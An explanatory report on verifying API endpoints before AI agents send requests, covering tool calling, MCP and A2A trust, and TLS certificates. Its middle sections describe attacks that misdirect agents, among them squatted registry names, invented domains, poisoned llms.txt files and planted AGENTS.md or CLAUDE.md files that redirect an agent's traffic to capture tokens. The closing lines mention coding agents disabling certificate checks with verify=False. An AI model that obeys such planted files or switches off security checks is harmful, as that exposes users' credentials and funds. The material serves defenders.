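# Endpoint attestation for AI agents: checking that an API is the right one before sending a request

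## What would an agent have to verify before it sends a request?

Endpoint attestation is the practice of checking signed evidence about a network address before an AI agent sends a request there. Good evidence would show that the address belongs to the service the agent's user had in mind, and that the agent's operator (the person or organisation running it) has approved that service. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and can call outside services and act on what they return. Each service offers an API (application programming interface), the set of requests it accepts from other programs. An endpoint is the address where the service receives those requests, usually a hostname and a path, such as pay.example/v1/payments.

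An employee might forward a supplier's invoice to their company's purchasing agent and tell it to pay through pay.example, a fictional payment service the company already uses. The agent's software holds a payment token, a string of characters that pay.example accepts as permission to spend from the company's account. Before the software sends that token, a person or a program should check where it is going.

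### How the request comes about

A language model does not send requests itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for Claude models. A developer supplies a list of tools, which are operations the model can select, each with a name, a description and a formal definition of its arguments. Instead of an ordinary answer, the model can output a structured block that names a tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary code reads the block, performs the operation and puts the result into the next message to the model, which then outputs another such block or finishes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps, and there too the application executes the code.

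For the invoice, the model might output a call to a tool named create_payment, with an amount and an invoice number. The host application, the software around the model, then looks up the payment token, attaches it to the request and sends the request to pay.example. The reply enters the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. Because the host application holds the token and makes the connection, it is the natural place for a check. Web search and web fetching are exceptions. Anthropic's own servers run them, and the call usually reaches the developer's application only after it has finished, so Anthropic would have to make any check before the request is sent.

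What an agent has to verify depends largely on where the address comes from. If the developer wrote pay.example into the code of create_payment, the model cannot change it. If the tool accepts any web address as an argument, the model picks the destination, and text that influences the model can change that choice. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. The advice is meant to improve reliability, but a payment address is a good example of such an argument.

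Instead of writing each tool by hand, many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets agents list and call tools provided by other people's programs. These programs, called MCP servers, may run on the user's own machine or across the internet. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host application creates a separate client for each server, controls which connections to permit and enforces consent. The client asks the server for its list of tools, the model selects one, and the client sends the call. Because the server writes the descriptions of its own tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to distrust annotations about how a tool behaves unless they come from a trusted server. The host must work out which servers are trusted, and the protocol gives it little information for deciding this. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026),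 a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, notes that MCP has no mandatory cryptographic identity for servers, so trust rests on the server's web address or local path alone.

Agents can also hand whole tasks to other agents, and Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025. An A2A service describes itself in an Agent Card, a file in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) at a fixed path on its domain. The card gives the service's name and skills, how to authenticate, and an ordered list of endpoints. The client takes the first endpoint on the list whose format it supports (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), so whoever controls the card controls where the work goes. The client fetches the card before it has any reason to trust it. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, warns that a substituted card can send calls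 to another host or drop a requirement to authenticate.

### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every remedy for this relies on two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the input changes the output completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output, so a hash can stand in for a long document.

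A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. The signer computes a short value, the signature, from a document and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. If someone alters the document afterwards, the check fails. The same JSON data can appear with its fields in a different order, which changes its bytes and therefore its hash. Signer and verifier therefore have to rewrite the data into one exact form before signing or checking it, a step known as canonicalisation. Version 1.0 of A2A prescribes such a form for Agent Cards.

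A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed these exact bytes, but not who that holder is or whether the document is true. Anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second and sign a card for a payment service that does not exist. The Linux Foundation, in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, promotes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which seems too generous. Ghumare's second part of *A2A v1.0* (2026) is more careful: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity". After checking the signature, the client still has to decide whether it wants to deal with the organisation behind the key. In practice, it needs to hold a list of acceptable public keys in advance, called its trust root.

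### Six questions inside one

"Is this the legitimate endpoint?" sounds like a single question. For the purchasing agent it is at least six, and different mechanisms address them.

| Question | Kind of mechanism |
|---|---|
| Did I reach the host I named? | Certificate checking in TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS |
| Is that name the service I meant? | A signed registry entry or Agent Card that ties the service to its endpoint and keys |
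| Has my operator approved it? | A list or signed approval that the host application enforces |
| What code runs there? | Remote attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of the software on a machine |
| Did this reply come from the claimed source unaltered? | The source's signature on the reply, or TLS alone if nothing on the path decrypts the traffic |
| Is the content safe to act on? | No proof of identity; only filtering, narrow permissions and human confirmation |

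Suppose that the invoice is a forgery and asks for payment through pay-portal.example. The forger owns that domain and has a valid certificate for it, so the agent does reach the host it named, but that host is not the service the employee meant. As Metere (2026) writes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, "A valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." Asking the server for its name does not help either, because under the Model Context Protocol that name need not be unique and clients should not rely on it to tell servers apart.

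Suppose instead that pay-portal.example is an honest payment firm, correctly listed in a public directory, but the company's finance department has never reviewed it. The agent can verify the firm's identity but still should not send it the token, because approval is the operator's decision and no outside directory can supply it. Approval can also cover only some of a server's operations. For example, the company might let the agent create payments at pay.example but never let it change a payee's bank details.

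The code running at pay.example probably matters less in this case. The company has a contract with a firm it can sue, and it relies on that more than on any particular build of the software. The code matters more when a service promises something about how its software handles data, such as keeping no copy of the text customers send, because customers cannot see from outside whether the service breaks that promise.

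The last two rows of the table concern the reply, so the agent can't verify them before sending. On a direct encrypted connection, the reply comes from the machine at the other end. But if the request passes through a relay, an intermediary that decrypts traffic and forwards it, the certificate check covers only the relay, which could change "payment failed" to "payment complete" without anyone noticing. A signature from pay.example on the reply would expose the change. The host application can decide in advance to require such signatures and to limit the actions any reply can trigger.

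A reply can also be unsafe even if it is authentic and unaltered. Suppose pay.example returns the invoice record with a memo, written by the supplier, containing an instruction to send next month's payments to a new account. Every identity check passes because pay.example did send that text. Shen and colleagues note that a language model cannot reliably distinguish retrieved data from commands it should obey. According to a post by the MCP maintainers, most of the hints that servers attach to their tools, such as whether a tool is read-only or destructive, help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. The hint that marks tools dealing with outside parties matters just as much after the call, because of what the output might contain (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

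### Two senses of attestation, and a reverse problem

An endpoint attestation is a signed statement in which one party vouches for an address. For example, it might state that a company's payment service is at pay.example/v1, uses a particular public key, and has the finance department's approval. The statement is signed with a key that the host application already accepts. Metere proposes a form of endpoint attestation for MCP in which a server publishes a small signed file and the host verifies it before calling any of the server's tools.

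Remote attestation, the older term, means checking what software a machine is running. The machine's processor holds a key certified by its manufacturer. The processor hashes the code that the machine loads and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The verifier compares the hash with that of a build it has examined. This is stronger evidence than a promise from the service's owner, but it covers only the hashed code. A thief could run an exact copy of pay.example's software on the right kind of hardware. If the receiving bank account is a setting outside the hashed code, the hash would match even though the money went to the thief.

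Discussions of "agent identity" are often about the opposite problem, which is how a server knows which agent is calling and on whose behalf. Servers usually solve this with OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account at another service. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules (2025), the client attaches an access token to every HTTP request. pay.example can use the token to check that the caller may spend the company's money, but the agent can't use it to verify pay.example. An agent that doesn't know where it is sending its credentials is worse off than one with none, because it could give them to an impostor.

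### What a wrong send costs

A person who follows a bad link to a fake payment page usually gives away little by opening it. The browser doesn't send the page login cookies from other sites, and the person enters a card number in a separate step after the page loads, so they have a chance to check the address first. Phishing still works because many people enter the number anyway.

The purchasing agent sends its token in the header of the first request, together with the invoice details. A counterfeit API therefore has both before the agent receives any reply, and rejecting the reply does not bring them back. *OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Lodderstedt et al., 2024), the internet standards community's guidance on using OAuth safely, lists this attack as "Access Token Phishing by Counterfeit Resource Server". How much the attacker gains depends on the token. A plain bearer token works for anyone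 who has a copy, until it expires or the company revokes it.

Lodderstedt et al. list two restrictions that limit the misuse of stolen tokens. A sender-constrained token works only for a caller that can prove it holds a particular private key, so a copy is useless without the key. An audience-restricted token works only at one named service. If the agent requested a token for the wrong host, pay-portal.example, the real pay.example would refuse it. But if the agent already holds a token for pay.example and sends it to the wrong host, the thief can use it at pay.example. The agent also cannot always tell whether the audience restriction took effect. MCP clients must name the intended server when they request a token, but IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026), a draft standard, describes token issuers that ignore the name and issue an unrestricted token, which the client has no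 standard way to detect from the response.

A false server might also use its reply to manipulate the agent. It might answer that the payment failed and that the agent should resubmit it with the supplier's full bank records. An accounts clerk might find that odd, but in the agent's loop the text goes straight into the context from which the model produces its next call, and no person may see it first. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a malicious file in a public code repository led a developer's assistant to use a second tool to extract data from private repositories. The case is only indirect evidence because it involved no false server, but someone who controls the entire reply surely has at least as much opportunity to manipulate an agent as someone who controls one file.

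The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call and that clients show the inputs before sending them. Human confirmation helps only if the prompt displays the destination and the person knows what the destination should be, and it presumably helps less after dozens of prompts in a day. A host application can check the hostname more reliably than a person can, because it can compare every character with a stored value on every request. If the stored value is correct, the application will reject a wrong hostname such as pay-portal.example, however plausible it looks to a reader.

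## How do agents end up sending requests to the wrong endpoint?

A stored hostname protects the purchasing agent only if it was right when someone saved it, nobody has changed it since, the same company still owns the domain, and the network delivers requests for that name to that company's machines. Researchers have measured how common wrong and abandoned names are, but the evidence on rewritten settings and hijacked networks comes mostly from laboratory tests and a few incidents.

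### Lookalike servers in registries

A developer who wants to connect an agent to pay.example may not know the address of its MCP server, and will probably look for it in a public registry of MCP servers. The developer copies the registry entry into the host application's configuration file. The entry is a web address if the server is remote, or a command that downloads a program and starts it on the developer's machine if the server is local. The program makes its own connections with whatever credentials the developer gives it, so choosing the wrong program is at least as bad as choosing the wrong address.

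Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025 and found that the registries did not meaningfully review submissions. One of the six was npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, where developers often mark an MCP server by adding "-mcp" or "-mcp-server" to a product's name. No rule reserves those names for the product's maker. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Many of these are probably harmless, since unrelated developers can each write a connector for the same product, and Li and Gao did not count the impostors. But a developer who finds both pay-mcp and pay-mcp-server can't tell from the names which, if either, the payment company wrote.

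An attacker who wants to exploit this needs little more than an account and a plausible name. OX Security, which sells security software, reports in its summary *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Shen and colleagues also cite community reports of people squatting on tool names in two registries, Smithery and Glama. If the false server is remote, the agent connects to the host in its configuration, which has a valid certificate and offers tools with the expected names. Nobody has checked whether that name belongs to the service the developer meant or, in a company with no review process, whether the operator approved it.

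A request can also go to the wrong server even when every address in the configuration is correct. If two servers offer a tool with the same name, the host application has to keep track of which one the model selected. Li and Gao found that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, always called the tool that came first in its list, even when the model had selected the other server's tool. The other three hosts they tested did not have this fault, and Cursor may have fixed it since. Shared names are common, and the tool name "add" appeared 379 times in their data. If the purchasing agent had a second server with its own create_payment, a host with this fault could send the invoice details there, and a certificate check would pass because the host did reach the server it called.

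### Names that a model invents

Sometimes the model supplies an address from memory instead of looking it up. Models generate text that is plausible given their training data, but a plausible address may not exist. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test in which the internet security firm asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which date from April 2025, where to log in to 50 brands. The questions were ordinary, such as one from someone who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand and 5 to other businesses. The other 28 were parked (registered but not in use), had no content, or were unregistered and available for anyone to buy.

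That evidence comes from older models and concerns login pages rather than APIs, but the problem is wider. *Phantom Squatting*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports that models consistently invent domains for real brands and that attackers are already registering such domains to intercept traffic. The invented addresses can include API endpoints as well as web portals. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, a 2025 paper, reports that models also put invented or expired domains into the programs they write. This seems worse than a wrong answer in a chat, because the program may contact the false address every time it runs, long after anyone has looked at the code.

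The best figures for more recent models concern software packages rather than hostnames. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of those still available could reach users of four AI providers at once. Within six months, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

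Models are much worse at giving addresses for things newer than their training data. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested them on GitHub repositories, whose addresses consist of an account name and a repository name. For repositories created after a model's training data ended, the model gave a wrong address almost every time. The wrong answers were also fairly predictable, so an attacker could register the likely ones. The most common wrong address for a repository made up between 9% and 35% of the wrong answers, depending on the repository, and the five most common made up between 24% and 84%. If pay.example launched a new API next month, an agent that guessed its address might be wrong as often, though one that searched the web first would presumably do better.

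The model itself may not notice a suspicious address. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 popular models on 61,845 deceptive web addresses, and the models often accepted them. The deception was in the parts of an address that a domain's owner can choose freely. For example, the owner of pay-portal.example can create pay.example.pay-portal.example, which begins with the name of the real service, pay.example, but leads to the forger. *ClaimMirage* (2026) is about a related weakness, in which claims that an owner writes into a domain name change a model's judgement of whether the domain is a threat.

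A model can also copy a wrong name from a source it has good reason to trust. Many software companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which holds setup instructions for AI agents. Researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to packages that were missing, misspelled, moved or out of date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. Some files also pointed to expired domains and abandoned hosting addresses that anyone could claim. Pandex set up test packages that reported back when run. The first report came within four minutes, and some of the agents that ran the packages were at Fortune 500 companies.

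In Pandex's tests, the user only asked the agent to build a project from the vendor's documentation, so the agent did roughly what a careful developer would do. GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time. Pandex also found one name that someone else had already claimed and filled with real malware. This is probably the strongest evidence that agents in real use follow wrong names, but it concerns packages. Nobody seems to have measured how often these agents send API requests to invented hostnames.

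To exploit any of these invented or outdated names, an attacker has to guess the name correctly and register it, which costs a few dollars for a domain and nothing for most packages. The agent then gets a normal reply instead of an error. As with the lookalike servers, nobody checked whether the name belongs to the intended service.

### A rewritten configuration

Even if the developer saved the right address, something may change it later. Coding agents are particularly exposed because they can edit files, including their own settings. When such an agent starts in a folder, it usually reads an instruction file there, such as AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent treats the text as guidance from the developer, even if someone else wrote it.

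The security firm Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer and described it in *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026), which Mynavi News summarises in Japanese in *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). The file contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package, but Forever's software blocked the installation. Websites can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and the protections that stop a downloaded program from running do not apply to plain text.

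The researchers reproduced the attack, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Codex also added the attacker's server to its settings. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders loaded the server too.

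The researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md to test whether other products had the same weakness. In it, they told Claude Code to save a small settings change, which they described as the address of a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. Claude Code saved it in about half of the tests. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. They could also run code within the same session in about a fifth of the tests, Help Net Security reports. Mynavi News reports that Claude Code processed remote code about 50% of the time, but Help Net Security quotes the researchers directly and is probably more reliable.

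The false endpoint in this test stood in for the AI model itself, which is more serious than a false tool server. The agent sends everything in its context to the model's API, so the attacker would read the invoice and the supplier's details. The attacker would also write the model's replies, which determine what the agent does next. The purchasing agent's host application would not send the payment token to the model's address, but the attacker wouldn't need the token. The false model could output a call to create_payment, and the host application would attach the token and pay.

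The redirect has so far appeared only in the researchers' own tests. The real file on the customer's computer targeted Codex and tried to install malware rather than redirect requests. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses changes that look wrong, so the rate in everyday use could be well below half. But the starting conditions are common. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, although they may not be typical.

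Attackers can plant such instructions in other ways. Check Point, another security firm, found a flaw that let an attacker route a developer's session through a hostile server and capture tokens and keys. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* (in Finnish) notes that the flaw has since been fixed. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious software library that wrote its own AGENTS.md. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the danger of a library that can already run code on the machine. That is a fair point about libraries, but it does not apply to the Downloads folder, where the attacker can at first only save a text file.

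An agent may need to follow a project's instructions on how to format code, but that doesn't justify letting a text file decide where the login token goes. Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. This seems too generous to the developers. The redirected connection looks normal from the host application's side because it goes to the address in the settings, and that address can have a valid certificate, but nothing checks whether the operator approved the new address. Some users do choose to send their traffic through a relay, which makes an internal gateway a believable excuse for the change.

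### A domain with a new owner

An address can also start leading to the wrong server without any change to the agent's configuration. Domains are rented by the year, and if the owner of an MCP server stops paying for its domain, someone else can register it.

In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX Security's research lead describes the firm's 2026 analysis of 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers, which shared 5,095 hostnames. About 117 of these hostnames (2.3%) no longer resolved, meaning that a lookup returned no machine to connect to. Six of them were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The article says the servers came from five registries, while Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* names three, but both give the same number of hostnames.

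The 2.3% figure overstates how many hostnames an attacker could take over, because a hostname can stop working while its owner still holds the domain. The six domains for sale account for only about 0.1% of the hostnames. An attacker could cheaply buy one of those six, take over the server's listing, and receive requests, with any tokens attached, from every agent still configured to call it. The attacker could also get a valid certificate, since that requires only control of the domain. OX counted hostnames rather than agents, so it is unclear whether any agents still call these servers, and the article reports no case in which an attacker bought one of the domains.

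The same thing can happen to accounts on GitHub. In Li and Gao's data, 99.16% of the links in four registries led to GitHub repositories. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and Li and Gao found 212 dead links whose account names were free for anyone to take. Another 304 links used the old names of accounts that had since been renamed. These are harder to notice because GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one. If somebody else registers the old name and creates a repository there with the same title, the forwarding stops and the link leads to that person's code. Together, the two groups make up about 1% of the links. Li and Gao checked only whether the names were free and did not try to take over any server, so their figures, like OX's, count possible takeovers, not actual attacks.

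An attacker can also take control of a server without any visible change of owner. The registry mcp.so lets developers publish sample configurations, and some developers forgot to remove their own credentials. Among 5,659 samples, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked in early July 2025. Someone with a token that had sufficient permissions could change a server's code under its existing name and its owner's account.

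In most of these cases the developer may well have asked whether the name was the right service, and "yes" was the correct answer at the time. The mistake is to treat that answer as permanent. The agent has no way to notice the change from the name alone, because the name is the one thing that has stayed the same. (An owner who keeps the domain can also change what the server does, which is a separate problem.)

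### A hijacked network

Before the host application can connect to pay.example, it uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn the name into a numerical address. Networks then pass the traffic towards that address. They choose the route using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which each network announces the addresses it can reach. An attacker who gains control of a company's DNS records can point the name to another machine. Attackers who control a network can also announce someone else's addresses, and if neighbouring networks accept the announcement, they will deliver the traffic to the attacker.

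This alone doesn't normally fool an agent that uses HTTPS, because the attacker's machine has no valid certificate for pay.example and the connection fails before the agent sends its token. But a hijacker can sometimes get a certificate too, as happened in the theft from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange.

KLAYswap's website loaded a piece of JavaScript from developers.kakao.com, a domain owned by the technology company Kakao. On 3 February 2022, attackers announced false routes for the addresses behind that domain. *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security* (Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues) explains that the attackers then asked ZeroSSL, a certificate authority, for a certificate for developers.kakao.com. A certificate authority is supposed to check that the applicant controls the domain, often by requesting something from it over an unencrypted connection.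 The false routes sent ZeroSSL's request to the attackers, who answered it and received a genuine certificate.

Visitors to KLAYswap then downloaded altered JavaScript over a connection their browsers treated as secure, and the script sent their transactions to the attackers. The users lost about $2 million. Internet Society's *KlaySwap* cites KLAYswap's own account that the attack lasted two hours. Both KLAYswap and Kakao had used encryption correctly.

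Such an attack requires far more than registering a domain for a few dollars. The attackers needed a network whose routing announcements other networks would accept, and The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack* says they planned the attack months in advance. APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) also discusses an earlier hijack against Amazon, but Birge-Lee and colleagues knew of no previous attack in the wild that had completely bypassed the protection of TLS in this way. Certificate authorities can make such attacks harder by checking a domain from several places on the internet at once.

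The victims at KLAYswap were people using browsers, but an agent that called developers.kakao.com during the attack could have been fooled in the same way. It would have used the right name, from an unaltered configuration, for a domain that still belonged to Kakao. Unlike in the other cases, its software would have checked whether it had reached the host it named. The check would have passed anyway, because the certificate authority had relied on the same hijacked route when it issued the certificate.

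## What do web certificates prove about an endpoint?

Nearly every agent that calls a remote API already checks the server's certificate before sending a request, because HTTPS requires the server to present one. The attackers in the KLAYswap case passed that check with a genuine certificate. The protection the check gives depends on what the client verifies and on how the certificate authority (CA) decided to issue the certificate.

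### One connection to pay.example

Suppose the model has output a call to create_payment and the host application is about to send it. The application looks up the IP address of pay.example in DNS and connects to it. DNS may return a false address, but that does little harm if the later steps work, because they depend on a key rather than the address.

The client and server next perform the TLS handshake, an exchange of messages that sets up encryption and authenticates the server. The current specification, IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), is a minor, backward-compatible update of TLS 1.3. The client sends the name pay.example, a random number and its half of a key exchange. The server replies with its own random number and half. Both sides use the two halves to compute the same secret key, which an eavesdropper cannot derive. All later messages are encrypted, but the client doesn't yet know whether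 it is talking to pay.example or an attacker.

The server then sends its certificate, a signed file that ties the name pay.example to a public key, along with the certificate of the CA that signed it. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes the usual chain, in which a root CA signs the certificate of an intermediate CA, which signs the site's certificate. The client follows the signatures up the chain until it reaches a root certificate it already holds. Browsers ship with a set of root certificates, and other software usually takes its set from the operating system or a library. If a signature doesn't match or a certificate has expired, the client should close the connection.

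The client also compares the name it asked for with the names in the certificate. A certificate for \*.pay.example covers api.pay.example, because the asterisk stands for exactly one part of a name, but not pay.example.pay-portal.example. The certificate doesn't contain paths such as /v1/payments, so if a hosting company runs many customers' tool servers under different paths of one hostname, the certificate can't distinguish between them.

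Certificates are public, so a thief could send a copy of pay.example's. The server therefore has to prove that it holds the matching private key, which it does in a message called CertificateVerify (*Certificate Verify*, documentation for the TLS library siotls). The server hashes the handshake messages exchanged so far and signs the hash. Those messages include a random number that the client generates for each connection, so a signature recorded from an earlier connection would not match. After this signature and a final integrity check succeed, the host application sends the request with the payment token attached.

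### How a certificate authority decides

The handshake proves that the server holds a key that some CA has tied to the name pay.example. The CA usually automates the check behind this. The server's operator generates a key pair and requests a certificate. The CA sends back a random string for the operator to publish, either in a file at a fixed path on pay.example or in a DNS record under that name. If the CA finds the string there, it signs the certificate. This takes seconds, and some CAs do it for free.

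A successful check shows that the applicant could publish something at pay.example at that moment. The CA does not investigate whether the applicant runs a payment business, keeps its promises or has any finance department's approval.

The check behind a certificate may also be old. A CA can reuse an earlier check when it issues a new certificate, and the CA/Browser Forum (2026), in which CAs and browser makers set the rules for web certificates, currently allows this for up to 200 days. The new certificate can then last another 200 days. A CA could issue a certificate on 5 December 2026 based on a check from 19 May, and clients would accept it until June 2027. If the domain changed hands in the meantime, the previous owner would still have a working certificate for it, but would have to intercept the domain's traffic to use it.

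### Making a CA harder to fool

By Hurst's count, Chrome accepts certificates from CAs with 43 different owners, and by default any of these CAs may issue a certificate for any name. The owner of pay.example can restrict which CAs may do so with a CAA record, a DNS entry that lists the CAs allowed to issue for the domain, and every other CA must then refuse. This protects the owner from a careless CA they have never dealt with, but an attacker who controls the domain's DNS can edit the record. Only CAs consult the record, so the agent does not benefit from it directly.

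A routing attack like the one on KLAYswap's users deceives even a CA that has chosen sound rules and followed them. Years earlier, Princeton researchers reported in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* that they had used real routing attacks to obtain bogus certificates from the five largest CAs, and they judged 72% of the domains in their data to be vulnerable. Checking the domain from several places at once helps because a false route often reaches only some networks. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* reports that Let's Encrypt began doing this in February 2020, and that the change added negligible delay and caused about as many failures for honest applicants as before.

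Let's Encrypt chose to run its checks from several locations, and a CA/Browser Forum ballot (2024) made this compulsory for all publicly trusted CAs, for both domain checks and CAA lookups. According to SwissSign, a Swiss CA, the rule took effect in September 2025 with a minimum of two remote locations at least 500 kilometres apart, and the minimum rises to five by December 2026. Bonjean (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, adds that since March 2026 the locations that confirm the result must lie in at least two of the regions served by the internet's address registries. According to a copy of the rules, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, one location may fail to confirm the result when a CA uses two to five remote locations, and two may fail when it uses six or more.

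An attacker now has to give almost all of these locations a false answer at the same time, which probably stops most local hijacks. An attacker could still succeed by spreading a false route across nearly the whole internet or by stealing the password to pay.example's DNS account, because every location would then get the same false answer.

### Public logs of certificates

Certificate Transparency gives a domain's owner a way to find out if a CA has issued a certificate for the domain to the wrong party. CAs submit their certificates to public, append-only logs run by several organisations. For each certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log, usually within a day. The CA puts the timestamps into the certificate, and the major browsers reject certificates without them. The owner of pay.example can watch the logs for certificates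 it didn't request, or pay a company to do so.

This would be worth little if the operator of a log could quietly delete an entry. To prevent that, the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the pair of results:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

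The operator signs the root, a single hash that depends on every entry. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The client hashes C, combines that hash with H(D), combines the result with the hash of A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. Nobody knows how to find a different certificate that would give the same root.

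An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A billion entries fit into a tree with 30 levels, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, so the proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A billion entries is a realistic number, since Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026), in Spanish, cites a count of 629.3 million new certificates in November 2026 alone.

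A consistency proof, a similar short list of hashes, shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones only at the end. The operator could still cheat by maintaining two trees and showing the false certificate to its victim but not to the owner of pay.example. Each tree would pass every test, and the fraud would be discovered only if the victim and the owner compared the signed roots they had received. Browsers normally check the signed timestamps when they connect, without asking for an inclusion proof, and rely on others to confirm that the operators kept their promises.

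Logs help a domain owner detect a bad certificate but don't prevent anyone from using it. The KLAYswap attack lasted two hours, so even an alert within the first hour would have left the owner very little time to respond.

### Revocation and shorter lifetimes

If the owner of pay.example finds a false certificate, or learns that someone has stolen the server's private key, they can ask the CA to revoke the certificate. The CA then adds it to a published list. A client that doesn't check the list will keep accepting the certificate until it expires.

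Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* describes two systems in Firefox, CRLite and OneCRL, which send browsers data on revoked certificates. In November 2026, Mozilla used them to protect Firefox users within three hours of learning about an incident at the certificate authority eMudhra. An agent's host application doesn't get this protection unless it uses Firefox or its developer has built something similar.

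The main security argument for short-lived certificates is that expiry works on every client that checks dates. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum voted on a schedule of reductions, which *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) sets out. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) records that 25 of the 30 CAs that cast a ballot were in favour. The table combines the limits on a certificate's life, listed in *shorter certificates are coming* (Helme), with the limits on reusing a domain check. The last column adds the two to give the longest time that can pass between a domain check and the end of a certificate that relies on it.

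| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 (now in force) | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

By 2029, the former owner of an expired domain will be able to keep a working certificate for at most 57 days, down from more than two years under the old limits. The schedule does not protect against a new owner who buys the domain to receive other people's requests, because that owner passes every new domain check.

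### Software that skips the checks

All of this assumes that the client performs the checks. Browsers generally do, but agents mostly connect through ordinary HTTP libraries, and such software has a history of failing to. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev, Iyengar, Jana and colleagues (2012) attacked the connections of non-browser programs and found that many accepted false certificates. These programs included payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal, which online shops used to send the same kind of request that the purchasing agent sends.

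One of the bugs was in both companies' PHP libraries, which made connections with cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. cURL had an option for checking the server's name, and the correct value was 2. The developers tried to turn the check on by setting the option to "true", but PHP converts that to 1, which turned off the comparison with the requested name. Georgiev and colleagues blamed confusing library interfaces more than careless programmers. cURL's maintainers later changed the option so that this mistake no longer disables the check.

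Today's common libraries verify the chain and the name unless a developer turns this off, so an agent framework written in 2026 starts from a much better position than a shop's software did in 2012. But nobody seems to have repeated the 2012 experiment on agent frameworks or MCP clients, and good defaults are easy to override. In Python's requests library, the setting verify=False turns off certificate checking. Programmers often use it to get past an error on a test server and then forget to remove it. A coding agent told to fix a failing connection can use the same short fix, and public code contains plenty of examples of it. How often agents do this is unknown and probably varies a lot between models.

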